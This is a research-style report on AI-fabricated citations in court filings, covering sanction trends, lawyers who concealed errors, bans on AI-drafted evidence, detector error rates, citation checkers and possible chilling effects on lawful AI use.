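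Neither count gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many documents people write with AI. Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented hallucinations with roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000 (*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, 2026). But many lawsuits end before anyone files a brief, and the 955 exclude errors that nobody noticed. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a proposal by Oliver Roberts to make US courts report AI-related sanctions to a central office. This would give a better count of penalties, but not of AI-assisted documents.

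### Better models, or errors that are harder to notice

Charlotin told Robert that hallucinations are "mostly a technical issue", and he attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools. He has built a citation checker, which gives him some stake in that view, but he also knows the cases better than almost anyone. Lee had expected technology to solve the problem by now, but wrote in the October article, "I was proved wrong."

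The main evidence against steady improvement comes from *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026). The researchers gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models, ranging from a GPT-3.5 model from late 2023 to GPT-5.1 from late 2025. Each had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked against two legal databases. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference number belonged to different cases.

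The early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o model from mid-2024 hallucinated 1.23%, but GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57%. If errors are independent, a brief with ten citations has about a 12% chance of containing at least one false citation at the GPT-4o model's rate and a 49% chance at GPT-5.1's. Newer models also wrote more citations per document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to check.

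Liu and colleagues did not test any of the GPT-6 models, so their results do not rule out a large improvement during 2026. But many of the briefs behind the 2026 decisions date from 2025, when people were using the models the study tested. Improvements to ChatGPT's default models therefore probably do not explain much of the fall so far.

Better tools could plausibly reduce errors, because a program that retrieves real judgments does not have to rely on what a model learned in training. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free connection that lets AI assistants search CourtListener, a large public collection of US judgments. But paid legal tools have not eliminated errors. In *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeals court disqualified a lawyer without pay in April 2026 over a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to Charlotin.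 The brief contained false quotations and cited a legal commentary that does not exist.

Another possibility is that AI now makes errors that are harder to notice. In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem often appears as false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Opponents and judges are more likely to miss these than an invented case. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) found that 933 (42%) of the 2,203 matters then in Charlotin's database involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for.

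Demir also tested what AI models do when the correct description of a cited case is missing. He gave them a passage from a US judgment and several possible descriptions of what a case cited there had decided. In 1,670 questions, he removed the correct description and made "none of these" the right answer. Six models that generate text chose a wrong description in 38% to 86% of these questions. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest, had the highest error rate, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer model, had the lowest. Demir used mostly small, cheap models and let them do little reasoning, so the strongest models might do better. The test still shows how a model can give a misleading citation to a real case.

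Invented material was still the usual reason people were caught. It appeared in 42 of the 50 newest decisions that Charlotin listed on 8 May 2026, while six involved only false quotations or misdescribed cases. Subtle errors may be rare, or judges may miss most of them, and the database cannot show which.

### Penalties since *Mata v. Avianca*

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case in which lawyers filed invented judgments, the judge ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them and to write to their client and each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison suspected at the time that the worldwide publicity would "inoculate a lot of lawyers", but he later called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*).

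The number of US decisions involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by 12 October 2026. These figures come from a count of Charlotin's data by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. The penalty in *Mata* did not stop the problem, but lawyers' use of AI also grew quickly, and the number might have risen faster without the penalty.

The largest penalties have grown much more than the typical one. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon lawsuit, two lawyers filed briefs that cited 15 non-existent cases. In orders from December 2025 and March 2026, the judge imposed $110,204 in penalties, made up of $15,500 in fines and about $94,700 in the other side's legal fees, according to Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026). He also permanently dismissed their client's claims. In June 2026 the penalty was considered the highest yet (OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court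 dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations*, 2026), but the judge called the case "a notorious outlier", according to ABA Journal.

The US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit imposed $30,000 in sanctions in March 2026, reportedly the most by a federal appeals court for fabricated citations (ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave*, 2026). An Ontario lawyer had to pay the Law Society C$31,150 in costs, which one expert considers the highest figure in Canada (Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026).

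But among US decisions that made a lawyer pay, Vaquill found a median of $3,000 in fines and fee awards, less than the penalty in *Mata*. Oregon's Court of Appeals has used a rate of $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation. At that rate, Ghiorso's penalty would have been at least $16,500, but the court capped it at $10,000, according to Law&Crime. Reed's single invented case would bring a penalty of $500, far below the $4,400 at which checking becomes worthwhile.

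Judges may choose small penalties because they want to correct the lawyer in front of them. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, recommends starting with "the least sanction necessary to correct the behavior" (Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judges Step Up Sanctions on Attorneys Misusing AI*, 2025). A small penalty may be fair to someone who has made one mistake, but it gives other lawyers less reason to check their work. Judges also disagree about when to penalise. In one Seventh Circuit appeal, the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions (UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*).

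The figures in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026), also from Charlotin, suggest that US judges are penalizing a smaller share of cases, although the article, written for Maryland's bar association, says judges' patience has "evaporated". Judges imposed a financial penalty in 97 of 524 recorded cases in 2025 (19%) but in only 58 of 668 in 2026 up to late July (9%). Referrals to disciplinary bodies fell from 11% of cases to 3%. Some of the 2026 cases were still unfinished, so the 2026 shares will probably rise. Even so, the record fines give an exaggerated impression of how judges usually respond.

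### Lawyers who hide the error

Courts and regulators have also suspended lawyers. In July 2026, an Ontario tribunal temporarily suspended a lawyer who had lied about using ChatGPT. This was possibly the first Canadian suspension partly due to AI use (Mach, 2026, *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer's license*). In November, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson for being dishonest about four hallucinated cases and for other violations (Court News Ohio, 2026, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*). In most of the best-known cases, the lawyer's response made the situation worse.

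| Case | Main penalty | What the lawyers did about the error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata*, New York, 2023 | $5,000 | Stood by the fake cases and filed "copies" of them | Charlotin |
| *Crabill*, Colorado, 2023 | Suspension for a year and a day, of which the lawyer had to serve 90 days | Did not alert the court and falsely blamed an intern | Vaquill |
| *Couvrette*, Oregon, 2025–26 | $110,204 and dismissal of the client's claims | Deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they were meant to support | Vaquill |
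| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, 2026 | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension | Did not disclose AI use when correcting the brief | Vaquill |
| Wilson, Ohio, 2026 | Indefinite suspension | Was dishonest about the fake cases | Court News Ohio |

In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and found that the seriousness of the error sets a baseline for the consequences, but delay, concealment and blaming others often determine how severe they become. The Ninth Circuit told the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* that it might have imposed a lighter penalty if they had disclosed the AI use and apologised.

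Lighter penalties for lawyers who admit a mistake are a sensible way to encourage honesty, and they help opponents, who can stop searching once the lawyer admits it. But they weaken the incentive to check, because the heaviest penalties then mainly deter lying after the error. If Reed plans to apologise as soon as anyone finds a false case, the penalty in the model should be perhaps $1,000 or a warning, not a six-figure award.

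### Who gets caught and who pays

Most people caught with AI hallucinations in US courts have no lawyer. By Vaquill's count, as of 12 October 2026, litigants without lawyers accounted for 885 of the 1,492 US decisions in the database (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). In Lee's UK collection, litigants without lawyers make up 64% and lawyers 18%, with the rest mixed or unclear. Neither count shows which group makes more errors per document.

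Self-represented litigants are caught more often than lawyers but rarely have to pay. They accounted for 28 of the 50 newest decisions on Charlotin's list of 8 May. None of them had received a financial penalty, and most received a warning. Of the 18 lawyers in those decisions, nine faced a payment, and three others still could because judges had ordered them to explain themselves. Judges sometimes dismiss a self-represented litigant's case instead. In April 2026, according to Charlotin, a California judge permanently dismissed one such litigant's claim against the bank Wells Fargo.

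This difference allows a rough test of the penalties. Lawyers bear nearly all the fines and are the only ones who can lose a licence, so if penalties were the main reason for the fall in cases, lawyers' share should have dropped. Langham's figures show that it barely changed, from 40% of US cases in 2025 to 38% in the first seven months of 2026. The database gained about 250 US cases between late July and mid-October, and comparing Langham's figures with Vaquill's suggests that roughly two-fifths of them involved lawyers.

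Better checking inside law firms should also have reduced lawyers' share, so the same test counts against it as the main explanation. The test is not conclusive. If lawyers' use of AI is growing faster than other people's, penalties or better checking could be preventing many errors without changing the share. The decisions are also too recent to show the full effect of the penalties imposed in 2026. But a cause that affects both groups, such as better tools or less noticeable errors, fits the figures more easily.

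### Repeat offenders

Some people cite fake cases again after being caught, although they should be the easiest to deter because they know that AI invents cases and that the judge will look harder next time. In the New York case *LeTennier*, a lawyer cited 23 fake cases, many of them after someone had pointed out the problem, and then told the judges that 90% of the citations were accurate. The court imposed a $5,000 penalty for the hallucinations, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. Masnick (2026) reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases.

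In Britain, a tribunal banned a foreign lawyer who had repeatedly failed to verify AI-assisted submissions (Dino, 2026, *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*). Banning the person rather than the tool is useful where fines have little effect. Wilson, the Ohio lawyer, already owed more than $647,000 in court judgments, including an earlier $7,500 sanction, so another fine would probably have changed little. A New York lawyer whom a judge ordered to pay nearly $39,000 had given the "runaround" to the lawyers who tried to collect from him (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

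A suspension stops a lawyer from making further false filings even if it does not deter other lawyers, provided that other courts follow it. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals extended one of the *Lnu v. Blanche* suspensions to the US immigration courts, where Sethi could otherwise have continued filing documents.

Penalties have changed some people's behaviour. In July 2025 a bankruptcy judge in Illinois fined Thomas Nield and his firm, Semrad, $5,500 after Nield used ChatGPT for research and cited non-existent cases. Two months later, Nield told Bloomberg Government that he had not used AI for legal research since. The firm, which previously had no AI policy, adopted one, made training compulsory, audited its work and dismissed Nield. The penalty probably made a repeat less likely, though Nield stopped using AI for research rather than starting to check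 its output.

There seems to be no published figure for the share of penalised people who offend again. News reports cannot supply one, because they don't cover lawyers who start checking every citation after a penalty.

### Courts with and without AI orders

No published study appears to compare the number of false citations in courts with AI orders and in courts without them. Around 40 US judges outside the bankruptcy courts had issued such orders by September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government, so a study would have plenty of courts to compare.

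Individual cases are weak evidence of whether verification duties reduce errors. The federal court for southern Texas issued an order warning lawyers and self-represented litigants to check AI output. Two months later, one of its judges wrote about a lawyer whose brief cited only one real case, which the other side had supplied (Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). The order didn't prevent that lawyer's errors, but nobody can count the lawyers who read it and checked their work.

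Comparing the database's totals for different courts would also be misleading. A court may adopt an order because it has had trouble with fake cases, and a judge who has written an order may look harder for fake cases. A court with an effective order could therefore record more hallucinations than a court without one.

A better study would take random samples of briefs from before and after a rule began, check every citation, and do the same in a similar court with no new rule. Researchers could then measure how many briefs contain false citations without relying on judges to notice the errors or write about them. Florida's rule on certifying citations began on 15 June 2026, which gives researchers a clear starting date. They would learn less about penalties, because Florida's judges could penalise lawyers for false citations before the rule began.

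## Can a breach be defined and proved?

Researchers can count false citations without knowing who used AI. To count breaches of a ban, they would have to decide which uses the ban covers and then find out how each author worked. A court that enforces a ban has the same two problems. A responsibility rule largely avoids them, provided the error is one somebody can look up.

### Where generation begins

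Bans on AI-generated evidence usually exempt spelling correction, transcription and similar help, which the Civil Justice Council calls "administrative uses". Without such exemptions, a witness could break the rule by letting a word processor fix a typing error. But exempt tools can change evidence. Suppose Reed, the lawyer in the invented example, records the neighbour saying, "It was off by, um, Tuesday, I think." A transcription program that tidies speech might drop "I think" along with "um", and a style checker might flag "I think" as a needless hedge to cut.

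The Council's interim report listed correcting grammar as an administrative use of AI. But the Council also thought that using AI to improve the grammar of a trial witness statement, or to find "a better way of expressing what the witness has said", would appear to go beyond what the strict rules of England's Business and Property Courts permit, even though a lawyer might make the same changes by hand. Those rules let a lawyer write down the witness's words, but the Council noted an argument that using AI even to help with that would break the rules.

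The Council asked whether parties should be able to translate statements with publicly available programs if they name the program. The other side would have the original statement and could run the translation again. This approach depends on whether someone else can check the output, which is easier to decide than whether translation counts as "generation". It would also work for transcription, because anyone with the recording can check the transcript, but not for a rephrased statement if nobody kept a record of the witness's own words.

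The Council's working group could not agree about legal research software, and the Council accepted that its distinctions "are not the same in different contexts". The Council also asked whether even the term "artificial intelligence" was clear enough for a court rule.

### Fifteen cases at twenty universities

Universities have the same difficulty with coursework. In *Mapping the Authorized Boundary*, Poudyal (2026) applied the published rules of 20 Australian universities to the same 15 ways a student might use AI, so any difference between universities had to come from the rules or from how Poudyal read them. Across the 300 results, the use was clearly prohibited in 40%, a potential breach in 32%, and permitted with conditions in 9%. In the other 19%, the documents didn't support an answer. No university's rules permitted any of the uses unconditionally.

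| What the student did | Permitted with conditions | Potential breach | Clearly prohibited | No supported answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI for an outline and disclosed it | 4 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Found sources with AI, then verified them | 3 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Had AI rewrite the language and disclosed it | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Submitted invented references from AI | 0 | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| Used AI for an outline and disclosed it, although the assignment banned AI | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

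The last row is good evidence for writing a ban into the task itself. Without that instruction, 11 universities' rules did not settle the question about the outline, but with it the answer was the same under all 20. A student would not have to search the university's policies to work out what was allowed.

The test was easy, though, because the student had plainly used AI and the assignment explicitly banned it. Poudyal did not test whether such a ban covers a spell checker or an AI summary at the top of a page of search results. The unanimous result therefore shows that an explicit ban overrides vaguer rules, but not that people agree on what the ban covers.

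The universities differed most on rewriting with AI. A student who disclosed it would clearly break the rules at five universities and could have permission at five others. Poudyal found the same split for a student who kept one disclosed paragraph drafted by AI, which suggests that many universities treat polished and generated text alike. The New South Wales ban on AI for witness evidence is clearer than most university rules because it explicitly mentions rephrasing.

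Invented references needed no special AI rule because older rules against fabrication already applied, which supports holding users responsible. But Poudyal found this prohibition clear at only 11 universities, so general duties can be vague too.

Rules are also clearer when they set a default for cases where nobody has given an instruction. Curtin University requires written permission to use AI, and its rules left only one of the 15 cases unanswered. RMIT University refers students to their course's rules but sets no default if the course has none, and its rules left ten cases unanswered. A rule allowing AI unless an assignment forbids it would be just as clear as Curtin's.

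The exact counts are uncertain because a second person, who classified 75 of the 300 combinations without seeing the original answers, agreed with only 43 of them (57%). The two often differed over whether a use was clearly prohibited or only a potential breach. If two people with a detailed codebook often disagree about what a policy forbids, students and disciplinary panels probably will too.

### False cases with no proof of AI use

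In *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal that the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026, a lawyer's brief cited two cases that do not exist. The lawyer admitted this and admitted checking too little, but she could not explain where the cases came from and denied that anyone had used generative AI to write that part of the brief. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the judges did not determine how the citations originated. They removed the citations and the related arguments and referred the matter for discipline anyway, because lawyers must verify what they file whether or not they use AI.

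Under a ban on AI drafting, the court would have had to disprove the lawyer's denial. The false citations alone would not have been enough, since people sometimes made up citations before chatbots existed. Liu and colleagues mention one that a US court discussed in 2009. But observers easily assume that AI is responsible. A database of AI failures listed *Smith* as an AI incident, although its published criteria exclude judgments that do not establish where the false citations came from.

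The Nebraska Supreme Court had already taken this approach in March 2026 in *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal in which a lawyer filed a brief full of invented cases and quotations. The lawyer denied using AI and blamed careless copying from Westlaw, a cracked laptop screen and filing the wrong draft. The judges did not believe the story about the draft, but they did not decide whether the lawyer had used AI, because their analysis would have been the same either way. They struck out the brief, dismissed the client's appeal after checking the divorce decree for obvious errors, and referred the lawyer for discipline.

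The denial was apparently false. Jimenez, a lawyer who writes about divorce, reports that the lawyer who made it later admitted using AI, and that the court suspended him in April. The judges had been able to act a month earlier without that admission.

A responsibility rule may still require proof of fault. Nebraska's duty of candour forbids lawyers to make false statements to a court "knowingly". The judges in *Prososki* agreed with courts that consider failing to review a brief adequately enough to meet that requirement. This makes the duty much easier to enforce, but it also treats a careless lawyer almost like a liar. A separate duty to verify citations would avoid stretching the word "knowingly".

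Even when a court knows that a party used AI, it may care more about whether the filing misstates the law. The federal court in Nebraska requires each brief to include a certificate that the author used no generative AI or that a person verified the generated text. When a plaintiff used AI but left out the certificate, Judge Gerrard declined to strike the document because it contained no "substantive misrepresentations of law", according to a list of court orders kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray. He only warned that repeated violations could lead to sanctions.

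Courts can sometimes establish that someone used AI. Some people confess, as Applewhite did, and a search of a phone or computer may reveal the prompts. But a court can rarely set a trap like ICML's, so it would usually have only the finished text.

### What a detector's flag is worth

Software that estimates whether AI wrote a text only partly solves this problem, because it can also flag documents that comply with the ban. Suppose people file 10,000 documents under a ban and 5% break it. A detector that catches 80% of the forbidden documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 400 of the 500 forbidden documents and 95 of the 9,500 permitted ones. About one in five of the 495 flagged documents would be permitted.

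In general, if b is the share of documents that break the rule, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of innocent documents that it wrongly flags, the innocent share of flagged documents is:

(1 − b)f / [bs + (1 − b)f]

The answer depends heavily on b, because a flag is weaker evidence of a breach when more people obey the ban. If only 1% of documents broke the rule, the same detector would flag 80 forbidden documents and 99 permitted ones, so most flags would be wrong. If 25% broke it, fewer than 4% of flags would be wrong.

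A regulator that relied on flags alone would discipline 95 innocent people in this example, even though a one-in-five error rate might seem good enough for a civil court, which usually decides what is more likely than not. The risk also grows with the number of documents a person files. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 1%, a lawyer who files 50 honest documents a year has about a 40% chance of at least one false flag.

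### Measured error rates

The best detectors now wrongly flag far less human writing than the example assumes. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram, the detector used in the ICML study, on 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts. Pangram wrongly flagged one, or 0.02%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as 0.11%.

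But Pangram missed many abstracts that AI had rewritten. It labelled 26.5% of them as fully human-written in the social sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences, and the rate varied greatly depending on which model had rewritten them. With the health-science figures, Pangram would catch about 274 of the 500 forbidden documents in the example and wrongly flag about two others, so fewer than one in 100 of its flags would be wrong.

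Detectors score higher in tests on text that is entirely human or entirely AI-generated. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, both correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts in its sample. But a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would still have about a 13% chance of classifying all 200 correctly. Pangram advertises 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), but that figure is little evidence of how it performs on text that a person wrote and AI edited.

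AI-edited text is harder to detect, and a ban on rephrasing depends on detecting it. Pangram and GPTZero can both label a document "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false flags rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" labels as AI use and accepted less confident results. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero's labels with those of an earlier version of Pangram on 1,000 articles, of which Pangram had labelled half human and half AI. GPTZero gave 118 of them a different label, including 108 that Pangram had labelled AI and GPTZero labelled human. A lawyer accused on the basis of one detector's result could therefore produce a contrary result from the other.

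Part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure. The detector Pangram labels text as AI-assisted only once the editing passes a threshold, according to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026). Other tests define AI-edited text differently. A court that relied on such a label would let a software company decide how much editing breaks the court's rule.

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested several detectors, including Pangram and GPTZero, and drew the conclusion in its title. Courts that allow grammar correction but forbid rephrasing have much the same enforcement problem.

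Detection is also becoming cheap. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* found that leading general-purpose AI models now match specialised detectors and almost never flag human writing. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with Sol, one of these models, and $376 with Pangram, so lawyers may start routinely testing their opponents' witness statements. A flag would be a fair reason to ask for notes or prompts, but a poor reason to punish anyone without further evidence, since it cannot show whether a permitted tool, such as a translation program, produced the wording.

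### How citation checkers work

A citation checker examines the finished document, so it does not matter who or what wrote it. It finds each citation and looks up its reference number in a database of judgments. It then compares the case name, searches the judgment for any quoted words, and checks whether the judgment supports the lawyer's point. Simple checkers only confirm that the case exists.

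Liu and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how well AI models do all this. They took 1,000 excerpts from briefs that lawyers had filed before 2022 and put errors into half of them. They then added 300 AI-written descriptions of court decisions, most of them wrong. The errors included non-existent cases, names that did not match the reference number, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and false statements of what a case decided.

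The researchers gave some models search tools and up to 30 steps to check each excerpt. With these tools, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, up from 58.2% without them, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Opus 4.8, found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Newer models may do better, but a lawyer using either system would have had to check the passages it flagged and could not have assumed that the rest were correct.

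About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contained an error. The share should be far lower in an honest lawyer's brief, so, as with detectors, a larger share of the flags would be wrong. But a person can usually check a flagged citation by opening the judgment, whereas an author wrongly flagged by a detector may have no way to prove that they wrote a sentence themselves.

Some false flags came from gaps in free databases. The benchmark's test set included 132 correct citations that a lookup in the free database CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, while GPT-5 flagged 25% and found many of the others elsewhere. Free copies of judgments also often lack the official page numbers, which helps explain why GPT-5 found only 52.8% of the wrong page references. A court that rejected every citation missing from a free database would penalise people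 who cite obscure but real cases. Canada should have less trouble because its free database, CanLII, is nearly complete for decisions since 2001.

Checkers can also find mistakes that AI did not cause. GPT-5 found more than ten citation errors that lawyers had made in the original briefs years before ChatGPT was released.

### Compulsory links

Courts could instead make whoever writes a filing check its citations first. National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025) proposes that lawyers link every citation to an official website or a reputable legal database. A lawyer who tries to link an invented case should find nothing to link to. The judge's staff can then open each source with a click, and anyone can see that a missing link breaches the rule. New York's Commercial Division adopted a similar rule in 2020, which requires links to documents already in the court's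 electronic file and lets judges require links to cases and statutes.

This would probably stop many invented citations with little effort, especially if the court's software also checked the case name against the linked page. Otherwise, a link to the wrong case could go unnoticed. The invented case in *Ayinde* had a real judgment's reference number, so a link would have led to that judgment.

The proposal exempts self-represented litigants unless the court orders otherwise, and it excuses lawyers who certify that linking would be an undue burden. The first exemption helps people who cannot use commercial databases, but self-represented litigants account for most of the US decisions in Charlotin's database, so the rule would miss much of the problem. A better rule would let them attach a copy of a judgment or link to any free source, and would offer them help finding one.

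### Errors that no database reveals

The brief in *Prososki* cited *Simons v. Simons* on when an appeal court will overturn a refusal to award legal fees. *Simons* is a real Nebraska decision, but it does not address that question. A link to it would have worked, and a simple checker would have confirmed that the case exists, so someone had to read the judgment to find the error. Demir's figures suggest that such citations are common.

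On Liu and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5 found 83.2% of the false statements about what a case or rule provides. That result is less encouraging than it looks, because 258 of the 300 AI-written descriptions were wrong, and a program that rejected every one would have found all the errors in that part. Real disputes are also less clear than the benchmark. Lawyers often argue that an old decision supports a new point, and a checker could mistake an ambitious argument for a false one. A judge has to decide whether the lawyer's reading is mistaken, dishonest or merely unpersuasive.

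Some harmful text contains no false statement. The Civil Justice Council warned that AI tools can reproduce biases from their training data, and that lawyers may find these harder to identify than hallucinations. A chatbot summarising the dispute over the roof might write that the homeowner "claims" the cover was off while the roofer "explains" that it was on. Both people said what the summary reports, but the wording makes the roofer sound more reliable. Checking citations would not reveal this problem, and a responsibility rule that punishes only inaccuracy would not clearly apply.

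A witness statement that AI has reshaped may contain no checkable error. Under either kind of rule, nobody can prove that the evidence changed unless there is a record of what the witness first said.

A duty to keep a recording or the first notes, as the reasoning in *R v FGD* suggests, would therefore help enforce both. It would apply whatever tool the lawyer used, and a missing record would be easy to prove. Courts would have to decide when the other side may see the record, because notes of witness interviews are often confidential. The recording would also begin too late if the neighbour had already discussed the roof with a chatbot at home.

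## Do the rules discourage lawful and useful use?

If it is unclear whether a style checker "rephrases" a witness's evidence, a cautious lawyer will switch it off, even if the court would have allowed it. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful and useful conduct for fear of breaking a rule. Critics have predicted one since US judges issued the first AI orders in 2023. AI use has grown so much since then that a large general effect is unlikely, but overall growth is weak evidence about the people who read rules most carefully.

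### Staying well inside the line

The idea that a rule can discourage lawful conduct comes from American free-speech law. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court considered a libel rule that made critics of officials guarantee the truth of every factual claim. The judges feared that people would withhold even true criticism because they might be unable to prove it or to afford trying.

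Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, developed this worry into a general theory, which Penney (2022) summarises in *Understanding Chilling Effects*. The law is uncertain, courts make mistakes, and defending a case is expensive. People who know their conduct is lawful must therefore allow for the chance that a court will decide otherwise. If the penalty is heavy enough, they avoid even lawful conduct that is close to what the law forbids. Schauer distinguished this from "benign" deterrence, which stops only the conduct lawmakers wanted to stop.

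The theory applies to responsibility rules as well as bans, because a penalty that makes people check their work can also make them give up AI. In the earlier example, Reed's $200 check of the brief was worthwhile when the penalty was above about $4,400. Suppose the chatbot also saves Reed $600 of work. After paying for the check, Reed is $400 better off but still has a 0.5% chance of a penalty, because the check can miss a false case. If the penalty is between about $4,400 and $80,000, Reed uses the chatbot and checks its work, which is what the court wants. Above $80,000, Reed stops using the chatbot because the expected penalty is more than the $400 gain.

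A vague duty makes this range much narrower. Suppose Reed fears that a judge who learns about the chatbot will treat a debatable reading of a real case as a careless AI error. If this risk adds 4.5 percentage points to the chance of a penalty, whether or not Reed checks the output, Reed will stop using the chatbot at any penalty above $8,000. Most real penalties are below that amount, but a lawyer who has read only about the six-figure award in *Couvrette* may not know this.

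A ban also discourages lawful uses that resemble the prohibited ones. If correcting a witness's grammar with AI saves Reed $100, but Reed sees a 2% chance that a judge in New South Wales will call it rephrasing and exclude evidence worth $10,000, the expected loss is $200 and Reed will correct the grammar by hand. The ban also prohibits some useful work, such as a faithful AI draft of a witness statement, but the court chose to accept that loss. With precise wording, both kinds of rule discourage fewer lawful uses.

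Penney considers Schauer's theory too narrow because people also adjust their behaviour to what they think others expect, even when no penalty is likely. With clearer rules, a lawyer might still avoid ChatGPT because senior colleagues think using it is lazy, or because disclosing AI use tends to reduce readers' trust.

### The 2023 warning about standing orders

Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued the first US standing order on generative AI on 30 May 2023, three days after The New York Times reported on the fake cases in *Mata*. He required everyone appearing before him to certify that they would either not use generative AI to draft filings or have a person check the results. Other judges soon wrote different orders. Michael Baylson, in Pennsylvania, required parties to disclose any use of "Artificial Intelligence", while Gabriel Fuentes, in Illinois, required them to name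 the tool and explain how they had used it.

Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023), in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, argued that court orders to disclose or certify AI use would "chill the use of technology" that could save money and help people without lawyers. Lawyers could not tell whether Judge Baylson's order covered the writing assistant Grammarly, or a legal database that used AI to understand searches. They also had to find out which judges had orders, and risked a penalty if they missed one. Having to give details of their AI use might expose their strategy. In a profession that was already "risk averse", the easiest response was to avoid the tools. Since Rule 11 already held people responsible for what they signed, Grossman and colleagues preferred public notices, or consistent court-wide rules adopted after public comment.

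Most of these orders allowed AI, so the prediction was mainly about the burden of declarations and certificates. It shows that a rule can discourage a use without forbidding it. In Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* (early 2024), Grossman gave the example of orders that require lawyers to save their prompts. Grossman said lawyers would worry about revealing confidential work and decide, "Just don't use it."

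Such orders could hardly have had a large national effect at the time, because only about 2% of the more than 1,600 federal trial judges had one. Some may have encouraged use, because a lawyer unsure whether a judge would tolerate ChatGPT could learn from the order that using it was acceptable if someone checked the output. Peter Kang, a federal magistrate judge in California, told Law360 that he saw his order partly as a way to educate lawyers, who kept saying they had not known that AI could invent cases.

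### A third of the lawsuits in two counties

In November 2026, Stanford researchers published the first study to measure AI-assisted writing in US state trial courts, which handle nearly all of the country's cases. More than a third of the civil lawsuits filed that year in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection cases, showed signs of it, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). In Santa Clara, the share among complaints filed by people without lawyers rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that about a third of lawyers' complaints there also showed signs of AI.

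The researchers could not simply run a commercial detector, because legal documents use a narrow vocabulary and repeat standard phrases, which leaves fewer clues to who or what wrote them. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, Stanford HAI's summary of its own study, reports that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. Pangram's very low rate of false flags on scientific abstracts therefore does not guarantee that it works on court filings.

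To choose sensible settings, the researchers needed filings that AI had almost certainly helped to write. They used Charlotin's database to find most of the nearly 1,000 filings they collected in which judges had flagged fake citations, and combined these with comparison documents to form a collection called PhantomDocket. A second method, ScoreMix, adjusts the detector's scores and estimates how many new complaints look more like the filings with fake citations than like those written before ChatGPT.

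The result is an estimate for a group of complaints and does not prove that any particular person used AI. The reference filings are also unusual, because the people who wrote them were careless enough for a judge to notice. A lawyer who edits an AI draft thoroughly may produce text that looks quite different, so the method could miss many careful users. It could also wrongly count the ordinary style of self-represented litigants as a sign of AI. That error is unlikely to explain the rise from 19% to 72%, since people's ordinary style probably didn't change so much in two years.

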